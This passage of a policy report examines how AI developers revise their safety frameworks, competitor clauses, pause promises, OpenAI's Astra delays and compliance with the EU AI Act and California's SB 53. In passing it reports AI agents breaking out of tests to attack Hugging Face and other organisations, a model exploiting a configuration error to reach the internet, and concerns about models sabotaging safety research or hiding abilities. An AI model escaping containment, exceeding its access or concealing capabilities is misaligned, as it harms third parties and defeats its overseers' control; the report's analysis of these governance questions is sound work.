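Companies were also more often silent about weakenings than about strengthenings (70 per cent compared with 52 per cent, under the strict reading). Zhu uses this difference to compare two explanations from organisational research. Structural secrecy, the theory that Vaughan drew from the Challenger launch, would explain gaps in a changelog, because its writers don't see everything their colleagues changed, but not why changes that look bad are left out more often. Decoupling would explain the difference, because a company that maintains a formal structure partly for display will tell outsiders what it has added and say less about what it has loosened.

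The evidence for decoupling is weaker than those two percentages suggest. Under the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears: 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings were silent. Companies mentioned the topics they had loosened nearly as often as those they had tightened, but they more often left out the direction or substance of the change when they had loosened something. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, but four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings each.

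Zhu acknowledges an innocent explanation, that the people who write changelogs may write more about the new measures because they designed them and are enthusiastic about them. A finding of decoupling would also need evidence of what companies did, and this study compares only documents. It shows that companies present their revisions flatteringly, but a company could do that and still test its models carefully.

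### Learning or loosening?

A company could reply that a good framework has to change as the company learns which tests work. The first frameworks may have promised things that turned out to be useless, so repeated weakening isn't proof of bad faith. Revisions can also strengthen commitments. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

This reply gives a good reason to revise a policy, but it doesn't justify leaving the changes unexplained. A company can say what it learned, and listing the changes takes very little work compared with revising the policy.

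Counting clauses can't separate learning from loosening. Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, scraps its multiple-choice biology exam and instead has novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. A clause-by-clause comparison would show that a clear threshold of 80 per cent had gone, but the new test is much closer to the real danger. If Larkfield scraps the exam and promises "appropriate evaluations", it has loosened its policy. Four observations would help outsiders tell such cases apart:

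- whether the company cites a finding that others can check
- whether the new rule does the old rule's job at least as well
- whether the company made the change before it knew how its next model would score
- whether the new rule has since delayed or altered a release

Real cases are less clear-cut. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic fully reassessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources used to develop it, or after six months' worth of later improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with a risk report every three to six months. Zhu classifies the change as a weakening, and a sudden jump in ability just after a report might go unexamined for longer than before. But the reports come at least as often as the old six-month limit, so the new rule may work better if models improve steadily.

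The order of events at xAI raises more suspicion. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyber abilities in the company's draft framework. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. They may have been badly chosen, since a model can do well on a benchmark without being much use to an attacker. But xAI did not publish an explanation for the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed the thresholds because they were flawed or only because Grok 4 exceeded them.

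## What happens when a safety promise becomes costly?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model barely constrains a company until it has such a model. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were close enough to their own thresholds for the promise to matter. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had ever had to pause. OpenAI suspended part of its training after an accident, and separately restricted a model it had flagged in its own tests.

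### The promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched rising levels of model ability with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

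The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to prevent it. Under the looser October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

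Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
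| Current ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protecting weights against theft by states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, write a case that the risks are acceptable | Once a model can fit two years of AI progress into one, pursue a list of public goals |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |

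Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good.

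Neither promise applies if one close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry is likely to be greatest. Both promises use the firm word "will", but their conditions depend on evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point. Anthropic now has to do more only if it has evidence about its rivals, whereas it previously needed evidence about a rival before it could do less.

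Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
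| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes how Anthropic reports on models between risk reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again; guarantees the fully unredacted risk report to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version |

None of these versions restored the promise to pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that the two promises do not cover, a commitment it can keep even if it decides not to pause.

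Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI researchers working alongside human ones bring it back to normal. Under the July change to the research threshold, Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, even though AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened without it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that the trend will continue. That aim is sensible, but a model could do a great deal of Anthropic's research without triggering the policy's strictest duties. The threshold would also be met if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

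### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one company stopping alone does not remove the danger, because the total risk depends on every developer. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. The world might end up less safe than if the careful company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

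A pause by one developer would not be futile if it led rivals or regulators to act. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that a leading developer considered the risks serious, and that it could have prompted action on the collective problem. They doubt that a report calling the risks unacceptable but still justifying the model's release would have the same effect. No leading developer has paused long enough to show whether others would respond, though OpenAI's short pauses later in the year offer a small test.

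The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. Deciding whether a model had crossed one left considerable room for judgment. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before abolishing that threshold, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached it, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like.

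The timing looks bad, much as it did when xAI dropped its cyber thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them. But Anthropic explained its reasons, and it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which included some of what crossing the threshold would have required. The episode supports Anthropic's claim about perverse incentives, but critics also have grounds to suspect that the incentive had an effect.

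Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the later levels. Its announcement of version 3.0 cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic had not defined the higher levels and could have defined them loosely enough to meet easily, but it wrote that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

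Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real. They argue that if one developer cannot solve it, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, and they judge that the company is doing less than its own reasoning requires. They acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult.

### Trust and imitation

Several prominent critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the company was not going to pause, it was right to admit this in advance. He complained that people had relied on the promise. Many people who worried about AI had seen it as a compromise that let Anthropic carry on for the time being because it would pause if it could not meet its own conditions.

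Some public evidence suggests that Anthropic encouraged this belief. When a critic wrote that the original policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Those conversations were private, and his is the only account of them. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise.

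Anthropic's defenders can point to the exception and to the company's having always reserved the right to revise the policy. Mowshowitz replies that the exception read like an emergency measure. It applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic may now cross one first. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged how the political environment would look by 2026, but argued that the new transparency commitments still matter to some degree. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

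Other developers might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, since many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2026, Meta replaced a promise not to release high-risk models with a promise to release them with safeguards, but the similarity to Anthropic's change does not alone show that Meta was copying it. That August, OpenAI instead added precautions beyond those in its framework.

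Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more positively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, though by its own reasoning it would then lose its influence. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last option. They valued the new risk reports, especially because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard.

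Their approval has conditions. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact, and it is required to bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances. They suggested a few easy ways to bind the company more firmly, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a rule requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. By April Anthropic had met two of its new goals, launching some ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were early steps, so they are weak evidence of whether it will meet a goal that conflicts with a release.

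### What companies may do if a rival is careless

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. The clauses differ in how much a company must prove and whether it must tell anyone.

| Framework | Trigger | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of risk | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
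| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | DeepMind may not adopt its own recommended protections | No duty to announce the decision |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay until its own case or safeguards are strong enough | The duty based on a lead ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has one |

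OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three that let a company relax its safety commitments. If every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, none could respond to a rival's weak safeguards by adopting weaker ones. If several companies used DeepMind's wording, each could cite the others as a reason to do less. Anthropic's current version instead gives the company a duty when its rivals behave well, but not when they behave badly.

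No developer is known to have used any of these clauses. This is moderately good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, since it would have had to announce the change. DeepMind could use its clause without anyone outside the company noticing. Anthropic no longer needs an exception much, because it has removed most of the duties that the exception would have suspended. If it now wants to justify a dangerous model mainly by pointing to its rivals' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

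### Safeguards that Anthropic paid for

Anthropic most clearly kept an expensive promise in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. By then its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though it also could not show that the risk was high. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous content.

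The framework seems to have driven this decision. Anthropic writes that it developed better classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and it had been describing its plans for them since October 2024. But this is the company's own account, written later to explain a change of policy. Some other developers without Anthropic's policy have since adopted similar classifiers, so Anthropic might eventually have done so without the promise. Outsiders can test the classifiers by using the model, but they cannot test the security of the weights this way.

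Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet in the same month. Version 2.2 removed the requirement to protect weights against sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the threats in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. Anthropic had also relaxed a rule in 2024, after completing a round of tests three days late. It disclosed the delay and then extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In both cases, Anthropic adjusted a rule as it began to constrain the company, though neither change amounts to abandoning a promise.

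Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but it expected later levels to cost far more. Oliver's efficiency predictor suggested that developers would readily protect their weights because the weights are valuable property. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved the stronger standard, for security against state-backed attackers, to its list of recommendations for the industry, so the prediction seems to hold only up to a certain cost.

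In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

The Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require this restriction. Version 3.0 had removed references to cyber operations, and no threshold in the versions in force that April concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic seems to have made a costly decision that its framework did not require, which supports its claim that it can act cautiously without a binding rule. The restriction was also good publicity for the model's power. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards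 that send some requests to a weaker model. Still, the restriction delayed general sales of a finished model by about two months.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. The company then suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the time to isolate its research systems and monitor more of its training.

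The other reason was Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

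OpenAI's framework required the restrictions on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI linked them to the threshold when it announced them. Axios also suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this may be the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

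The accident, on the other hand, seems to have prompted the two-week suspension. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two, and the company wrote in August that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But that remark referred to all the safeguards, which also had to deal with Astra, not just the suspension.

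It is less clear whether OpenAI fully kept its promise on Astra. In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until the safeguards are good enough. It stopped some of the work and continued the rest under stricter rules. That satisfies the promise if those rules were good enough for the work that continued, but a stricter reading would require all development to stop until OpenAI had finished strengthening its protections. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The rollout began within days (Fortune, 2026), less than five weeks after the first warning.

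OpenAI published some evidence that its safeguards had improved. In a simulated version of the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the older model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and some of the improvement may date from before the delay.

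The slowdown cost OpenAI money, though nobody outside the company can calculate the total. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. That is a tiny share of OpenAI's quarterly revenue, which Liu (2026) puts at $6.7 billion in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The delay probably cost more, but Sam Altman still expected the next model soon and warned only that later ones would be affected.

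Liu also reports the doubts of sceptics, who pointed out that outsiders could not inspect the improved security and that a safety pause could hide a disappointing training run. Investors were already unhappy with OpenAI's growth, which made the delay more costly but would also have made an excuse more useful. OpenAI's detailed account of the new controls makes it less plausible that safety was only an excuse, but does not rule it out.

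A month later OpenAI stopped again. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. OpenAI had again acted in response to an incident, and the improvements it made in August had evidently left a gap. But it was willing to stop twice in one summer while its rivals carried on.

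### Models held back, and a pledge of computing power

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that some think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

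The report shows that staff are worried, but it doesn't show that either company has decided to withhold a finished model, or that a framework led it to do so. Developers always have unreleased models, and some may be unfinished. Anthropic's policy offers one way to check. Within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, the company must publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk assessment. If Anthropic named a threshold in that discussion and explained a decision to delay release, that would be good evidence that the framework influenced the decision.

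OpenAI made its best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023, when it pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

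The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, it would have to give the team 20 units over four years, an average of five a year. If the company later used 1,000 units a year, the team's share would be 0.5%. The wording leaves open whether work by other teams counts, and the four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept the pledge. It published no schedule or accounts that would let anyone check.

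The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 may be harder to neglect than the company's promise to the superalignment team, although the two 20 per cent figures measure different things. The superalignment team had to ask for its share, whereas the monitoring adds overhead to each training run it covers, and a manager would have to change the company's rules to avoid it.

### Is it better to drop a promise or keep it unused?

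The test in the section on Oliver's typology gives these results:

| Act | Type | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, 2025 | Acquiescence for the classifiers; conduct unknown for security | The framework |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 2026 | Compromise | Expected cost and competition |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 2026 | No code, since the framework made no such demand | The model's hacking ability |
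| OpenAI restricts Astra, 2026 | Acquiescence, or compromise if "halt" means all development | The framework |
| OpenAI suspends training twice, 2026 | No code, since the framework made no clear demand | Security incidents |
| OpenAI pledges 20 per cent of its computing, 2023 | Avoidance, if the reports are right | Unknown |

Anthropic's change counts as compromise because the company openly kept part of its old commitment and withdrew the rest. One could also call it manipulation, since the company rewrote a rule before the rule could bind it. Any developer's announcement of such a revision could be classified either way.

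A safety promise can affect a developer's decisions before it is triggered. Suppose Larkfield has promised to pause at a threshold that none of its models has reached. The promise is already affecting its decisions if it is building the safeguards and has planned for a delay, but is only for display if its executives have privately agreed never to pause. Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment was useful before it took effect, because staff knew they needed the safeguards to launch a more capable model.

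Anthropic said that by 2026 it had come to doubt that it could or should keep its later commitments on its own. Leaving them in the policy would have preserved its reputation without telling anyone how it expected to behave. Dropping them was therefore less ceremonial than leaving them in, but it lost the company some of the trust they had earned. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations would avoid this kind of admission. The admission was not fully open, since Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not properly identify about two-thirds of the material changes.

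But being honest about weakening a rule does not itself improve safety. Anthropic closed a possible gap between its policy and its practice by weakening the policy, and its staff and critics lost a promise they could have quoted when a dangerous model was ready. A company that still intends to keep such a promise, and is spending money to be able to, does better than one that withdraws it. OpenAI's handling of its computing pledge appears to have been worse than either, because the company did not withdraw the pledge and, if the reports are right, did not give the team what it had promised.

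## How have companies answered binding law?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had a say in it. Companies have to follow laws, but they often have some choice about how they do so. The EU AI Act lets developers choose how to show that they comply, and California's SB 53 lets each large developer write much of the rule it must then follow. Companies have used this freedom in different ways, and regulators only began to examine the results in the second half of 2026.

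### Three answers to the EU's code

The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, a month before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to makers of the most capable models. Zhu notes that signatories must maintain a safety framework and send every update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

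Companies do not have to sign, but those that decline must show in some other way that they obey the Act, and the Commission has warned that it may ask them for more information. It also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment in the first year.

| Company | Answer in summer 2025 | Stated reason | Type of answer to the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
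| Anthropic | Signs all three chapters | The Code promotes transparency, safety and accountability | Acquiescence in signing |
| OpenAI | Signs all three chapters | Europeans should have capable and secure models | Acquiescence in signing |
| Google | Signs all three chapters, with reservations | The Code may give Europeans better access to AI, but could slow development | Acquiescence in signing |
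| xAI | Signs the safety chapter only | It supports AI safety, but the rest harms innovation and the copyright rules overreach | Compromise |
| Meta | Refuses to sign | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act | Defiance |

Google's complaints about the Code resembled Meta's. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, worried about departures from EU copyright law and about exposing trade secrets. But Google signed the Code, and companies are classified here by what they did. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta would not sign. Meta's refusal openly defied the Code but broke no law. Meta still has to obey the Act, and it publishes the kind of safety framework that the Code requires of signatories.

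Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate and fine companies. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies replied. These are the only two companies known to have received such requests, and both had signed the whole Code. This shows that a signature is poor evidence of how a company runs its tests, but not that signing is worthless, since the Commission was responding to incidents that both companies had disclosed.

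It is not known how well Google, xAI and Meta have met their duties since August. Meta's case would be especially informative, because the Commission could ask what Meta does in place of the measures it rejected. If the substitutes worked as well as those measures, Meta's objection to the Code would look stronger.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own text binding

California took a different approach, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written shortly before it became law. Under the bill, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including outside testing. The bill sets no particular standard for any of them, so each developer decides what to promise.

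This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, promised independent testers four weeks with every new model and released one after 27 days, it would break the law and could owe up to $1 million. If it instead wrote "We involve independent testers where we judge it useful," it would still be describing its approach, which seems to satisfy the duty to cover the subject with almost no legal risk.

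Other parts of the law have the opposite effect. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But a developer may weaken its framework as often as it likes if it explains why. Read literally, the 30-day limit even allows it to loosen a rule, release a model and publish the new rule afterwards. It would have trouble hiding this, because the report it must publish at release has to summarise what it did to meet the framework's requirements.

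Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped public disclosure of the risks from internal models. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The duty to report accidents is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this, and if doing so materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems and caused $10 million of damage but hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it.

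Commentators disagree about whether lawmakers should have written firmer standards. The policy analyst Dean Ball, cited in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sees the law's open wording as a possible strength because AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best methods. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think companies should write their own either. She points to American accounting, which, unlike AI, has an expert non-profit body that writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight.

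### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and express its view of best practice, even where this went beyond the law.

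The state can fine Anthropic for breaking the thin document, but not simply for falling short of the detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic was minimising its commitments. Anthropic could answer that separating the documents lets it keep ambitious commitments in the voluntary policy, because its lawyers would want to delete the boldest ones if every sentence carried a possible fine.

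The first months under SB 53 give this defence little support. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the boldest part of its voluntary policy, even though SB 53 had never made the promise binding. Anthropic blamed competition, not legal risk, so the episode doesn't refute the defence. A single combined document would not have prevented the change, because SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove the promise and publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic did explain the change at length.

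The division is also incomplete, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic could still break the law by describing in its voluntary policy a safeguard that it knew didn't exist. A statement about its plans for next year would be much harder to prove false.

Anthropic had revised its compliance framework three times by July 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic promises in the document to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, in almost the same words as the statute. This closely follows the text of the law, but Anthropic withdrew the earlier versions, so readers can't tell whether the revisions made the binding document firmer or weaker. Anthropic has accepted the duty to publish a framework, but it is unknown whether the company follows it.

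### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains more specific promises, so critics could check whether the company kept them. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models at this level, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

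OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with the law.

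One weak point in OpenAI's reply is the wording of its own documents. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the framework was not ambiguous. So did Nathan Calvin of Encode, though his organisation sponsored SB 53 and has an interest in seeing it enforced.

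The second issue is measurement. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant. But if a safeguard depends on an ability that nobody can measure well, the company has to use its own judgment to decide whether the safeguard applies.

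To its credit, OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the safety report when it released the model. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release. That would have taken little effort, and critics could then have argued about whether the new rule was wise instead of whether OpenAI had broken the old one.

If OpenAI's reading was wrong but reasonable, and OpenAI held it in good faith, the exception in SB 53 should protect its statement that it had complied. According to the committee's summary, that exception covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might still be a violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case over the model is known to have followed. OpenAI's act counts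 as acquiescence if its reading is right, but as defiance if the Midas Project is right, because OpenAI left the duty unmet after the group had publicly identified the failure.

### Staying within the letter of the law

A company can also arrange its business so that a rule doesn't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms might do this under the EU AI Act. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Such conduct must comply with the letter of the law, defeat the law's purpose in some way and make economic sense for the firm. The paper sorts avoision into three tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes, and gives older examples from other fields.

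| Tier | What the firm does | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Places its product outside the law altogether | After the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals, which the rules did not cover |
| Exemptions | Fits its activity into an exception | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research |
| Categories | Stays inside the law but moves to a class with lighter duties | Chrysler designed a small vehicle so that American regulators would treat it as a light truck |

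Their main proposal for the first tier is a human "veneer". A firm has a person formally approve each output of its system, then argues that the system is too dependent on people to count as AI under the Act. The risk might hardly change, since people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. A frontier developer couldn't easily do this with a general-purpose model, but it could keep the model out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, so this was not a response to the AI Act. Staying out of a market also doesn't defeat a law's purpose as a veneer does, because fewer people there are exposed to the product.

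The second tier is now at issue in the Commission's inquiry. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Stanciuc's account of the planned investigations gives the argument against exemption, that the incidents could reveal a failure to assess risks during internal research. Neither company is known to have relied on the exemption, so it is only a possible avoidance strategy. If the exemption applies, the Act would have little force during testing, when these models did their damage.

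For the third tier, a dispute about Google shows that whether a release needs new evaluations can depend on how it is classified. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

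SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but not for every new feature. If Gallagher's inference is correct, Google avoided that duty for seven days. If Google's account is correct, the duty depends on whether the update substantially modified the old model. Outsiders can't settle either point from benchmark scores, because the same model can score much higher when it has more time to reason.

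Yew and colleagues offer the tiers as hypotheses and acknowledge that there was still little evidence of such conduct under the Act. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. That could give a small firm a strong motive to avoid the rules. €400,000 is a small sum for a frontier developer, which has more reason to avoid a rule that delays a release or exposes its secrets.

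### Lawsuits against the rules, and direct orders

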